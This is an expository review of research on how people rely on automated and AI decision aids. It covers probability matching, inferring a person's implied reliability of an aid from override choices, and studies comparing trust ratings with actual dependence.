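When people use probability matching, how often they follow an aid can equal how reliable they believe it is. A person who matches responds to alarms roughly as often as they expect an alarm to be true, so if 75% of alarms are true, they respond to about 75% of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants did this. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

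Matching is a poor strategy when a person cannot tell one alarm from another. Suppose she knows that 75% of alarms are true and gains equally from responding to a true alarm and ignoring a false one. If she responds to a random 75% of alarms, she will be correct on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of all alarms by responding and 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% by ignoring, or 62.5% altogether. If she responds to every alarm, she will be correct on 75%. In general, matching makes her correct with probability r² + (1 − r)², where r is the share of true alarms. This is lower than she would get from the better of always responding and never responding, unless r is 0, ½ or 1. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the better of those two strategies may change, but mixing them at random still won't improve on it.

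People also make this mistake in other settings. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices over several options even when this lowers the total reward, with matching as the extreme case.

If a matcher responds to 75% of alarms, that suggests she believes about 75% of them are true. A response rate of 100% from someone who uses the best strategy shows only that she thinks more than half of the alarms are true, whether 55% or 99%. A researcher can't interpret a person's response rate without knowing which strategy she used.

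Group averages can also hide what individuals do. If 75 people respond to every alarm and 25 respond to none, the group's response rate is 75%, even though nobody is matching. Researchers have to look at each person separately, as Bliss and colleagues did when they counted how many people used each strategy. Even when someone does match, their response rate reflects their belief about the aid's positive predictive value, not its overall reliability.

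Bartlett and McCarley connect matching with tasks in which people can't see the raw data behind the aid's advice. A baggage screener, by contrast, can see the X-ray image. If she responds to 75% of alarms, she may be ignoring the ones the image gives her good reason to doubt, as she should under the override rule. A 75% response rate could therefore come from random mixing or careful judgment.

### How efficiently people use an aid

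Researchers can also study behavior by comparing how much people gain from an aid with how much they could gain. Bartlett and McCarley showed people images made of blue and orange dots and asked which color was more common. The task was hard because each dot in a mostly blue image had only a 52% chance of being blue. Participants worked alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity without the aid and used seven models to predict their sensitivity with it.

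The table shows five of these models for the screener who is right 80% of the time and an independent aid that is right 90% of the time, when half the bags contain a target.

| Model | What the screener does | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin at every disagreement | 85% |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid at random in 90% of disagreements | 89% |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more accurate of the two, here the aid | 90% |
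| Best criterion | Shifts her criterion by the ideal amount after each output | 92% |
| Optimal weighting | Combines her evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better source | 94% |

Optimal weighting requires an aid that shows how strong its evidence is, while the other four need only an alarm or an all-clear. Bartlett and McCarley tested both kinds of aid and found that people did about equally well with each. Their sensitivity came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient of the seven models and fell far short of the ideal. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also reported inefficient use of an aid, in a security screening task.

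In the table, even a screener who shifts her criterion perfectly does less than two percentage points better than she would by always following the aid. If she combines her own judgment with the aid's recommendations badly, she does worse than the aid alone. Patton notes that this often happens, because people reject correct recommendations.

People seem to use an aid more efficiently when it is less reliable. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people's use of an aid was close to ideal when the aid did little better than chance, and became very inefficient as the aid improved. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, explains that this happens because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. A screener who is right 80% of the time could reach about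 81% with perfect use of a 60% reliable aid and about 96% with perfect use of a 96% reliable one, so ignoring the aid would lower her accuracy by less than one percentage point in the first case and by 16 in the second. Her efficiency would therefore be much lower with the better aid, although she behaved the same way with both.

Zhang and colleagues use "efficiency" in another sense. They compared the timing of students' answers with and without suggestions to see whether the suggestions helped or hindered their thinking. In most conditions of the first experiment, the suggestions did neither, but wrong suggestions on easy shapes made students less efficient. On difficult shapes, students were only about one percentage point more accurate with the 82% reliability figure than without a figure.

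People who use a good aid inefficiently may underrate it, but they may also judge its reliability correctly. In the probability matching model, the screener knows exactly how reliable the aid is but still loses accuracy because she chooses at random, with probabilities based on that knowledge. To infer her belief from her behavior, a researcher therefore has to specify how beliefs lead to choices, as fitted models of choice do.

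## Inferring a belief from a pattern of choices

How often a person overrides an aid depends on her confidence in her own judgment as well as on how reliable she thinks the aid is. Researchers who know her confidence on each case can try to separate the two. They assume a rule that links beliefs to choices, then find the belief about the aid's reliability (her "implied reliability") that would make the rule reproduce her decisions.

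Researchers usually start with the simplest override rule, p > r, on which Bhattacharya and colleagues based their predictions. Under this rule, a person overrides the aid when her confidence, p, exceeds the reliability she attributes to it, r. A researcher can therefore infer r by finding the confidence level at which the person starts to override.

### Finding the crossing point

The researcher must record the person's confidence before showing her the advice, because afterward it will partly reflect the aid's answer. The researcher then calculates, for cases where the aid contradicted her, how often she overrode it at each level of confidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction, so that they can compare her results with the best possible combination of her information and the AI's.

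Suppose a screener called 200 bags "present" and the aid gave each an all-clear. The table groups the bags by her confidence, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Confidence that a target is present | Bags | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 70% | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| 80% | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 95% |

If she applied the rule perfectly, the rate would jump from 0% to 100% at one level of confidence. Real choices are less consistent, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve such as the logistic:

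probability of overriding = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − m)))

Here m is the confidence at which she overrides the aid half the time, and k is how steeply the curve rises. For this screener, m is about 0.69, which under the simplest rule is the reliability she implicitly attributes to the aid. The steepness measures how consistent she is, not how good she thinks the aid is.

The method needs a lot of data. With these 200 bags, the standard error of the crossing point is a little over one percentage point. But a screener would have to examine about 1,500 bags to get 200 that she called "present" and the aid cleared, because in the earlier example with a 90% reliable aid, this happened only 13 times in 100. With 20 such bags, the standard error would be about four points. Some people also have no crossing point. If a screener overrides the aid at every level of confidence, the researcher learns only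 that her implied reliability is below the lowest level observed.

Combining data from many people provides more cases, but the resulting crossing point may not match any individual's. If half of the screeners override above 55% confidence and the other half only above 85%, the group's override rate is 50% at every level between the two. *Mix and Match* addresses this kind of problem by modeling a population as a mixture of types of decision-maker, each with its own way of relying on AI.

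### When one error is worse than the other

The simplest rule assumes that both errors are equally bad. To drop this assumption, let M be the cost of missing a target and F the cost of a false alarm. As before, once the aid has given an all-clear, the chances that it missed a target and that the bag is harmless are in the ratio p(1 − r) to (1 − p)r. Accepting the all-clear risks a miss, while overriding it risks a false alarm. She should override if the first expected cost is greater:

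M × p(1 − r) > F × (1 − p)r

Dividing both sides by M(1 − p)(1 − r) gives the rule in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) > (F / M) × r / (1 − r)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this reduces to p > r. If a miss is four times as bad and she believes the aid is 90% reliable, the threshold is lower. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, and a quarter of that is 2.25, or a probability of about 0.69. She should override an all-clear once she is more than 69% confident that a target is present.

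This is the same threshold as in the table. Her choices fit a belief that the aid is 69% reliable if she considers the errors equally bad, or 90% reliable if she considers a miss four times as bad. Economists call this an identification problem, because more bags of the same kind would locate the threshold more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

### Miscalibrated confidence and discounted advice

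Her reported confidence may also be wrong, and the effect on implied reliability depends on whether she reports the confidence she feels. Suppose she is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time when she feels 75% sure about a bag. If she believes the aid is 75% reliable, she will start to override it when she feels 75% sure, so her reported confidence gives the correct implied reliability. A researcher who replaced her reports with her actual accuracy would wrongly get 60%. But if she reports more confidence than she feels, the crossing point will be too high.

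In Bhattacharya and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, participants' own guesses were right on about 35% of the transcripts. In the groups with the best AI, participants' average confidence in their guesses was about 60%, even though the researchers paid them for accurate confidence reports. They also expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. Given their actual accuracy, they should have switched much more often, but their reluctance is less surprising if they believed, as they reported, that their own guesses were about as good as the AI's.

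People may also give advice less weight than they think it deserves, perhaps because they are reluctant to abandon their own answer. A common way to model this is to raise the odds of r to a power, w:

p / (1 − p) > (F / M) × [r / (1 − r)]^w

The person gives the advice full weight when w is 1 and ignores it when w is 0. The next table shows how several beliefs could produce the same crossing point of 69%.

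| How the screener chooses | Reliability that fits |
|---|---|
| Errors equally bad, advice gets full weight | 69% |
| A miss twice as bad, advice gets full weight | 82% |
| A miss four times as bad, advice gets full weight | 90% |
| Errors equally bad, advice gets half weight | 84% |
| Errors equally bad, full weight, but she says 69% when she feels 60% sure | 60% |

In all these explanations, she weighs probabilities and costs. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that emotions such as trust can often drive reliance instead. In that case, her threshold would change with her feelings about the aid even if her estimate of its accuracy stayed the same.

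### Experiments that narrow the possibilities

Researchers can start by telling participants the penalty for each error. Wiczorek and Meyer did this in their inspection task, where a miss and a false alarm each lost ten points. Stating the penalties removes some of the uncertainty about how participants weigh the errors, but a professional screener may still dread a miss more than a false alarm even when both lose the same number of points.

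The researcher can check for this by also looking at disagreements in the other direction, where the aid raises an alarm and the screener thinks the bag is harmless. If the screener thinks misses and false alarms are equally bad and the aid is 69% reliable, she will override an alarm when she is more than 69% sure that the bag is harmless. If she thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and the aid is 90% reliable, the required odds are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, so she will override an alarm only when she is more than 97% sure.

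With both thresholds, the researcher can solve for the belief and the cost ratio. Multiplying the two threshold odds cancels the costs and gives 2.25 × 36 = 81, whose square root is 9, the odds equivalent to a probability of 0.90. Dividing them cancels the belief and gives 36 / 2.25 = 16, whose square root is 4, the cost ratio. This works only if the screener thinks the aid is equally accurate on bags with and without a target. The same thresholds would fit a screener who considers the two errors equally bad but thinks the aid has a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of under 2%. She would have good reason to trust its alarms much more than its all-clears.

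Varying the payoffs helps distinguish a dislike of misses from a low opinion of the aid. Suppose each error carries a ten-point penalty, but the screener dislikes a miss as if it lost her another 30 points. A miss is then four times as bad as a false alarm, and if she believes the aid is 90% reliable, she will override its all-clears when she is more than 69% confident in her own judgment. If the experimenter raises both penalties to 100 points, her dislike matters less, because a miss now counts as 130 points and a false alarm as 100. Her threshold rises to 87%. Someone who considers the errors equally bad and the aid 69% reliable would have a threshold of 69% under both sets of penalties. The test assumes that the screener's dislike of a miss doesn't grow with the points at stake.

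Changing the payoffs can't separate a low opinion of the aid from a tendency to discount its advice, because r and w always enter the rule together. A bet on the aid can separate them, because the person doesn't have to give up her own answer. The experimenter lets her choose between a bet that pays five dollars if the aid is right on the next case and a lottery that pays the same amount with a known probability. If she prefers the bet when the lottery's chance of winning is 75%, but prefers the lottery when it is 80%, she probably thinks the aid's reliability is between those figures. As with the binarized scoring rule, her attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice.

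Economists call a series of such choices a multiple price list. In a related procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, she names the lowest chance of winning at which she would take the lottery. A computer then draws the lottery's chance of winning at random. She gets the lottery if that chance is at least as high as the one she named, and the bet on the aid otherwise. She does best by answering truthfully. If she believes the aid is 80% reliable but names 70%, and the computer draws 75%, she gets a lottery with a 75% chance of winning when she would have preferred the bet on the aid.

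Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, so their bets on an unfamiliar aid can understate how reliable they think it is. The experimenter can correct for this by also offering a bet that the aid will be wrong. Suppose a person values a bet that the aid will be right the same as a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, and a bet that it will be wrong the same as a lottery with a 15% chance. The two add up to 90% instead of 100%. If she dislikes both uncertain bets equally, each figure is five points too low, and she believes the aid has an 80% chance of being right.

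Betting is also slow. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) considered both procedures but judged them impractical because each participant had to report two beliefs for each of 160 images, so they used the binarized scoring rule instead. A researcher who needs only one or two estimates per person could use bets more easily.

### Inferring a tendency to switch

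Computational models of aid use fit many choices at once, but most estimate something other than a belief about accuracy. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, wanted to estimate how often people switch to an AI's answer in a one-answer design, where they see the advice together with the case.

Sixty people sorted 256 noisy images into 16 categories, such as cat or airplane. They alternated between blocks of 48 images with an AI's advice and blocks of 16 without it. Shading on the categories showed the AI's confidence. Participants weren't told how accurate the AI was, but they saw the correct answer after each image. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

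From the images without advice, the model estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and so the chance, a, that the person would have been right alone. It assumes that people keep their answer if the AI agrees and otherwise switch with probability s. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is therefore:

a + (1 − a)s

If someone would be right on 60% of such images without the advice but is right on 90% with it, she must have corrected 30 of every 40 mistakes, so s is 75%. Tejeda and colleagues estimated s separately for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the classifier. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the classifier was better.

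Another 75 people answered once before the advice and once after it, so the researchers could observe their switches directly. The pattern was similar, which supports the model. However, the model could still overestimate s because it treats all 15 wrong categories as equally likely mistakes. It therefore predicts that someone who is right 60% of the time will make the same mistake as the AI on fewer than 3% of images. If the person and the AI both mistake a noisy image of a cat for a dog, the model may count the person's mistake as a switch.

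The parameter s is a tendency to switch, not a belief about accuracy. Someone who switches 75% of the time when her confidence is "medium" may think the AI is slightly better than she is or far better. Participants reported their confidence only as low, medium or high, so a researcher inferring their beliefs would also have to know what probability each label stood for. Tejeda and colleagues did show that people used the advice well. Depending on the classifier, the average strategy did better than 87% to 97% of randomly generated strategies.

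Tejeda and colleagues suggest that future models could include people's initial beliefs about the AI and how those beliefs change. A model by van Maanen and colleagues, described in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, contains an estimate of reliability and updates it with a beta distribution after each success or failure. But the aid calculates this estimate from its own record and the operator's, so it shows what a well-informed observer should believe rather than what the operator believes.

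### Advice that speeds up or slows down a decision

Response times offer another clue to how people use advice. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would fly too close to each other. Participants worked alone or with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time.

The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model, which treats a decision as a race between evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict". The two build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes two effects that advice can have on this race. Excitation adds to the rate at which evidence builds up for the aid's answer, and inhibition slows the build-up for the other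 answer. Researchers estimate both effects by comparing aided decisions with similar ones that people made alone.

Suppose two aircraft are in conflict. Without an aid, a person's evidence for "conflict" grows by 2 units per second and her evidence for "no conflict" by 1, and she gives whichever answer reaches 2 units first. She answers "conflict" after one second. Now suppose an aid wrongly recommends "no conflict". If inhibition lowers the "conflict" rate to 1.4, she still answers "conflict", but after about 1.4 seconds. If excitation also raises the "no conflict" rate to 1.5, she wrongly answers "no conflict" after about 1.3 seconds.

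People in the air-traffic experiment were slower when they gave the right answer despite wrong advice. They mostly treated the 75% reliable aid as an advisor, which in the model means that its advice mainly inhibited the opposite answer. Advice from the 95% reliable aid also directly supported the answer it recommended, which the researchers interpret as people giving that aid more control over their decisions. This direct effect was stronger in people who reported more trust.

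Excitation and inhibition are response tendencies measured in units of evidence per second, so researchers can't use either as a probability. The model may still help with the identification problem, because the aid's influence is represented in the rates, while penalizing one error more heavily typically changes the thresholds, which are the amounts of evidence people require. This separation is imperfect because experimental changes rarely affect only one part of the model.

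### Estimating the weight of advice

Economists often ask people for a probability before and after they see an AI's prediction, then estimate how much weight they gave the prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but additional information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI and treated its predictions as independent of their own information.

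As Kovach and colleagues describe it, the underlying model is a generalized form of Bayes' rule. In terms of log odds, which turn multiplication into addition, a person's revised belief is:

log odds after advice = b × log odds before advice + c × log strength of the advice

The strength of the AI's advice is how many times more likely the AI is to give that advice if it is right than if it is wrong. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and treats the AI's advice as independent of her own information gives both a weight of 1, so b (the weight on her own information) and c (the weight on the AI's advice) both equal 1. If c is smaller than b, she underweights the AI relative to her own information, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

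The researcher supplies the AI's true accuracy, so the weight c absorbs any difference between that and the accuracy the person believes it has, and c can't be read as the belief itself. It is even harder to interpret if the researcher wrongly assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. Suppose an AI clears 90% of healthy scans but only 60% of the healthy scans that look suspicious to a radiologist, and still misses 10% of the diseased ones. For a suspicious-looking scan, an all-clear then has a strength of 60/10 = 6 instead of 90/10 = 9. A radiologist who knew this should override the all-clear when she is more than 86% confident that the scan shows disease. A researcher who assumed independence would expect a threshold of 90% and might conclude that she underrated the AI.

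Kovach and colleagues applied the same model to 377 US residents who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of probabilities. The AI was right on 76% of the images, and its "Under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time.

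The fitted weights were 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the participants' own beliefs. Advice that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 4, but with a weight of 0.51 it affects people only as much as fully weighted advice with a strength of about 2, which is right 67% of the time. The weight could therefore mean that people knew how good the AI was but used only half of that information, or that they thought it was right about two-thirds of the time. Kovach and colleagues accept that the model allows both interpretations.

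The experimenters had told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, both overall and for each age group. These participants revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others. But in a survey afterward, they still estimated the AI's accuracy at only 68% on average, so ignorance of its accuracy could still have been the main problem.

A single implied reliability also fits the data poorly. When people were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their average belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6%, which is the change Bayes' rule gives for an AI that is 92% reliable. People who were only slightly above 50% changed their belief by about eight points, which fits an AI that is about 58% reliable. But individuals may have responded very differently from these averages. If four in five people kept a belief of 97.6% and the fifth dropped to zero, the average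 would be about 78%, though nobody would have acted as if the AI were 92% reliable. Participants did leave their answers unchanged in 78.6% of all cases.

Two other models predicted the average revisions better. In the contraction rule, people move their estimate part of the way toward a probability that they associate with the recommendation. In weighted inertial updating, people keep their estimate if they already agree with the AI, and otherwise move it part of the way toward 50%. The fitted model moves it 56% of the way, so someone who was 90% sure of "over" would fall to about 68% after an "Under 21" recommendation. Both models estimate how much weight people give the advice, and neither requires a belief about how often the AI is right.

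The implied reliability depends on the choice of model because each model predicts a different point at which people would change their final answer. After an "Under 21" recommendation, the fitted Bayesian model predicts that people will keep "over" if they were more than about 67% sure of it, while the contraction rule puts this threshold at about 61%. Under weighted inertial updating, they would always keep it, because moving part of the way toward 50% never takes them past it. That can't be true of everyone, because the share of answers on the correct side of 50% rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after the advice, so some people must have reached or crossed the midpoint.

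## Studies that took several measures from the same people

Trust ratings, percentage estimates and choices may all reflect what a person believes about an aid's reliability. If they do, people who score high on one measure should tend to score high on the others, and a change in the aid should affect all three. Researchers can test this by taking two or more measures from the same people. In a dissociation, two measures of the same supposed belief differ in level, fail to correlate, or respond differently to a change in the aid.

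Most of these studies compare trust ratings with dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed them and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. A chapter of Patton's dissertation on the same question lists the individual correlations behind that average.

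### The correlation between trust and dependence

Patton looked for published studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by what people did, and left out studies that reported only how accurate people's answers were. Ten papers yielded 25 correlations, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. Squaring the average gives the share of the variation in dependence that trust accounted for, which was only about 2%.

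This is a problem for researchers who use dependence to measure trust, which Patton notes is common. If people's switch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the correlation is 0.15, someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average will typically have a switch rate only 3 points above average.

The average combines different kinds of behavior. In some studies people accepted or rejected an aid's output, and in others they chose whether to turn on an automated controller.

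| Behavior | Number of correlations with trust | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an alarm or recommendation (compliance) | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Accepting an all-clear (reliance) | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Choosing to use the automation | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

The tasks differed too, so these averages don't show that trust is more closely related to one behavior than another. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation with compliance. Patton points out that such selective reporting may have skewed the overall average.

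The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people. A sample of six could easily produce it if the true correlation were anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.97. Another six-person experiment of theirs gave −0.16. The lowest correlation, −0.23, is one of three negative ones that Lee and Moray found in a group of 18. With samples this small, the wide range is weak evidence that trust matters a great deal in some settings and not at all in others.

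Some people are also counted more than once. One paper by Chien and colleagues supplies five of the correlations, two from 360 people and three from groups of 120. If the three groups make up the 360, each person appears in the average three times. Patton describes 0.15 as a weighted average, but weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives about 0.17, with half of the weight on this one paper. Giving each of the ten papers equal weight raises the average to 0.23. The correlation is small by any of these methods, but it isn't precise to two decimal places.

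Patton averaged studies of monitoring separately and found that people who trusted an automated system more spent less time looking at it or checking it (average correlation −0.31). Patton suggests that eye movements may therefore be the best behavioral measure of trust, but that average comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six.

### What "twice as fast" can mean

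Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that manipulated the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose "twice as fast" as dependence. This kind of dissociation differs from a low correlation because both measures move in the same direction but by different amounts.

The size of the difference depends on how researchers put the two measures on a common scale. Suppose that raising an aid's reliability from 70% to 90% raises the average trust rating from 4.0 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale and the average switch rate from 40% to 50%. Trust has risen by 20% of its range (1.2 of the six points between the ends of the scale) and switching by 10%, so trust has risen twice as much. But if the standard deviation is 1.5 points for trust and 10 percentage points for switching, trust has risen by 0.8 standard deviations and switching by 1, so switching has risen more.

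Even with an agreed scale, there would be no reason to expect belief about the aid's reliability and dependence on the aid to rise equally fast. Under the override rule, a person's belief could rise by 20 points and she could be right to change few of her choices. If she used probability matching instead, her dependence would rise as fast as her belief.

If the researchers measured dependence as the rate of agreement with the aid, some of the rise would occur even if people ignored the aid, because people who are usually right agree more often with a more accurate aid.

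### When the aid changes but trust does not

Researchers can also find a dissociation between measures by changing the aid while people are using it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) recruited 139 people online for a simulated soil survey. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colors split 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an automated system's recommendation, and then kept their answer or switched. The researchers analyzed the 80 people whose first answers were accurate enough to suggest they were paying attention.

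Each participant judged six blocks of 50 images. For half of the participants, the system's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, by ten points per block, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew the system was imperfect but never learned whether an answer was right. After every ten images, they used sliders to rate how much they agreed that they could trust the system and that they were confident in their own abilities.

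Average trust did not change significantly in either group or differ between the groups, and self-confidence was also stable. But the switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the system was improving and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the difference between them was, because they ran in opposite directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the groups' switching diverged, but weaker evidence that switching changed in either group.

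Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. That may be right, but the switch rate can rise even if people don't notice that the system is improving. As the system improves, a larger share of the answers it disagrees with are wrong, and people are usually less sure of their wrong answers than of their correct ones. The table shows what would happen over 100 images to someone whose first answer is right 70% of the time. When the system disagrees with her, she switches from 20% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones.

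| | System is 50% reliable | System is 100% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where her first answer was right | 35 | 0 |
| Disagreements where her first answer was wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Switches | 13 | 12 |
| Switch rate | 26% | 40% |
| Final answers that are right | 69% | 82% |

Her switch rate rises by 14 points, although neither her opinion of the system nor her way of responding to it has changed. The trends in the experiment are about 10 and 15 points over the six blocks, so this effect could account for much of them. Researchers could check by calculating switch rates separately for right and wrong first answers, or for each level of confidence. If those rates stayed constant, the flat trust ratings and the changing overall switch rate would be consistent with each other.

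Alternatively, people may have sensed the change but their ratings did not reflect it. They had one clue: the system agreed with them more often as it improved. For the person in the table, agreement would rise from 50% to 70%.

A lack of feedback might explain the flat ratings. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, using a similar experiment in which 80 people learned the right answer after every image. Trust still did not follow reliability. The group that began with a reliable system trusted it more throughout, even though its reliability had dropped to 50% by the end. Self-confidence did not change either.

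The difference between the groups is less certain than the published test suggests, because the analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people. The test had 452 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many observations the analysis treats as independent. A comparison of two groups totaling 80 people would normally have 78, as in the 2024 experiment.

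Holland and Neyedli did not measure switching. They inferred from people's accuracy, which rose and fell with the system's reliability, that people had relied on the system throughout, perhaps out of complacency. The accuracy figures show that people used some of the advice. But they don't show whether people used more of it when it was good, because someone who always uses advice in the same way also becomes more accurate when the advice gets better, as in the last row of the table.

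In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which both of these studies followed, participants received no feedback, and their trust declined whether the automation was improving or getting worse. The 2024 study also differed from that experiment by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, which Holland and colleagues think may have changed how people saw the advice. Across these three similar experiments, trust fell in one, stayed flat in another, and stayed flat at two different levels in the third. Average trust did not rise in any of them as the automation improved.

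### Ratings, estimates and checking

These experiments did not ask for a percentage, so the flat ratings might reflect unchanged beliefs about accuracy or only an unchanged attitude. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, collected ratings, percentage estimates and measures of behavior. In the larger of two experiments, 60 younger and 60 older adults drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They had to avoid deer, with help from an automated warning system, while keeping a drifting square inside a box. They could see outside only while holding down the spacebar, and they couldn't steer the square while they looked.

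Sanchez divided the hour into 240 periods of 15 seconds and counted the periods in which a person checked the view at least once. More checking meant less reliance on the warning system. At the end, participants answered two seven-point questions about trust and estimated the system's reliability as a percentage. The system was right in 95.4% of periods for everyone. Ten of its 11 errors were false alarms for half of the participants and misses for the other half.

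The table shows how the measures correlated across the 120 people.

| | Trust rating | Percentage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage estimate | 0.54 | |
| Checks in all periods | −0.24 | −0.13 |
| Checks during alarms | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Checks when there was no alarm | −0.34 | −0.17 |

All the correlations with trust were statistically significant, but none of the correlations between the estimate and checking were. Sanchez writes in the discussion chapter that trust and perceived reliability were not significantly related and that both were strongly related to reliance, but the published table and a footnote in the results chapter contradict this.

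The correlation of 0.20 looks odd because it means that people who trusted the system more checked its alarms slightly more often. This is probably because the two groups experienced different kinds of error. In the false-alarm group, 50 of 60 alarms were correct (83%), compared with 50 of 51 (98%) in the group that experienced mostly misses. The false-alarm group therefore had good reason to check alarms more often, and it did, but it also gave higher trust ratings. Combining the groups produces a positive correlation between trust and checking, even if the two were unrelated within each group.

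The system's silence was correct in 179 of 180 periods for the false-alarm group and 179 of 189 for the other group. The second group checked more often during these periods, again with good reason. Yet the groups' percentage estimates did not differ significantly, as one would expect if people were judging overall reliability, which was the same for both. No one could have predicted from a single percentage that one group would check alarms and the other silences.

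Participants may also have understood the percentage differently. They typically gave estimates below 95.4%, but that figure counts every quiet 15-second period as a correct decision. Someone in the false-alarm group who considered only the alarms would have been right to answer 83%.

Older adults' answers also didn't match their behavior. They trusted the system more and gave higher estimates of its reliability than younger adults did, but they checked its alarms more often. Sanchez suggests that they needed longer to learn which kind of error the system made. The timing of the errors may also have weakened the correlations. Trust and estimates were both lower when the errors came in the second half of the hour, so the answers at the end partly reflected recent events, while the count of checks covered the whole hour.

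### Beliefs about the aid and the benefit people get from it

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 US adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers told them that the system was 95% accurate and kept only those who could recall this figure at the end. Before the aided pairs, participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10, and estimated both the system's accuracy and their own as percentages.

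Although participants knew the stated figure, they put the system's accuracy at 88% on average. The median was 95%, but lower answers, including one of 19%, pulled the average down. Participants underestimated their own accuracy by much more. After the unaided pairs, they thought it had been about 64%, when it was 82%.

Trust ratings and accuracy estimates correlated at 0.61, close to Sanchez's 0.54. The researchers then compared both with each person's improvement, measured as a share of the possible improvement. For example, someone who went from 26 to 33 correct answers out of 40 removed 7 of her 14 errors and scored 50%.

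| Measure taken before using the system | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 0.18 |
| Estimate of the system's accuracy | 0.25 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | 0.32 |
| Estimate of the system's accuracy minus estimate of own accuracy | 0.27 |

All of these correlations are modest, and with 160 people the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Improvement also differs from dependence, because most people can improve both by following a system that is 95% accurate and by correcting its errors.

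The system was wrong about two of the aided pairs. The 130 participants who had said they trusted it answered an average of 1.06 of these two pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for the 30 who had said they didn't. On similar pairs without the system's advice, both groups averaged about 1.6 correct. Participants who trusted the system therefore seem to have been more likely to accept its mistakes as well as its correct answers, though the researchers had not planned this comparison and one group was small.

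Before using the system, 134 of the 160 participants said it was better than they were at matching faces, but only eight accepted every one of its decisions. These two results can be consistent, because a person who thinks she is right 64% of the time overall may still be certain about a particular pair, and the override rule lets her keep that answer. On average, though, participants overrode the system too often. They got 91% of the aided pairs right, but would have got 95% right by accepting every decision. They seem to have expected to fall short of that, since on average they predicted they would get 81.5% right with the system's help.

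*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an older series of experiments in which belief and choice differed more sharply. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. Before starting, some students estimated how many errors an automated detector would make in 200 trials, and others estimated this for a human helper. On average, they expected 14 errors from the detector and 46 from the human, equivalent to accuracies of 93% and 77%.

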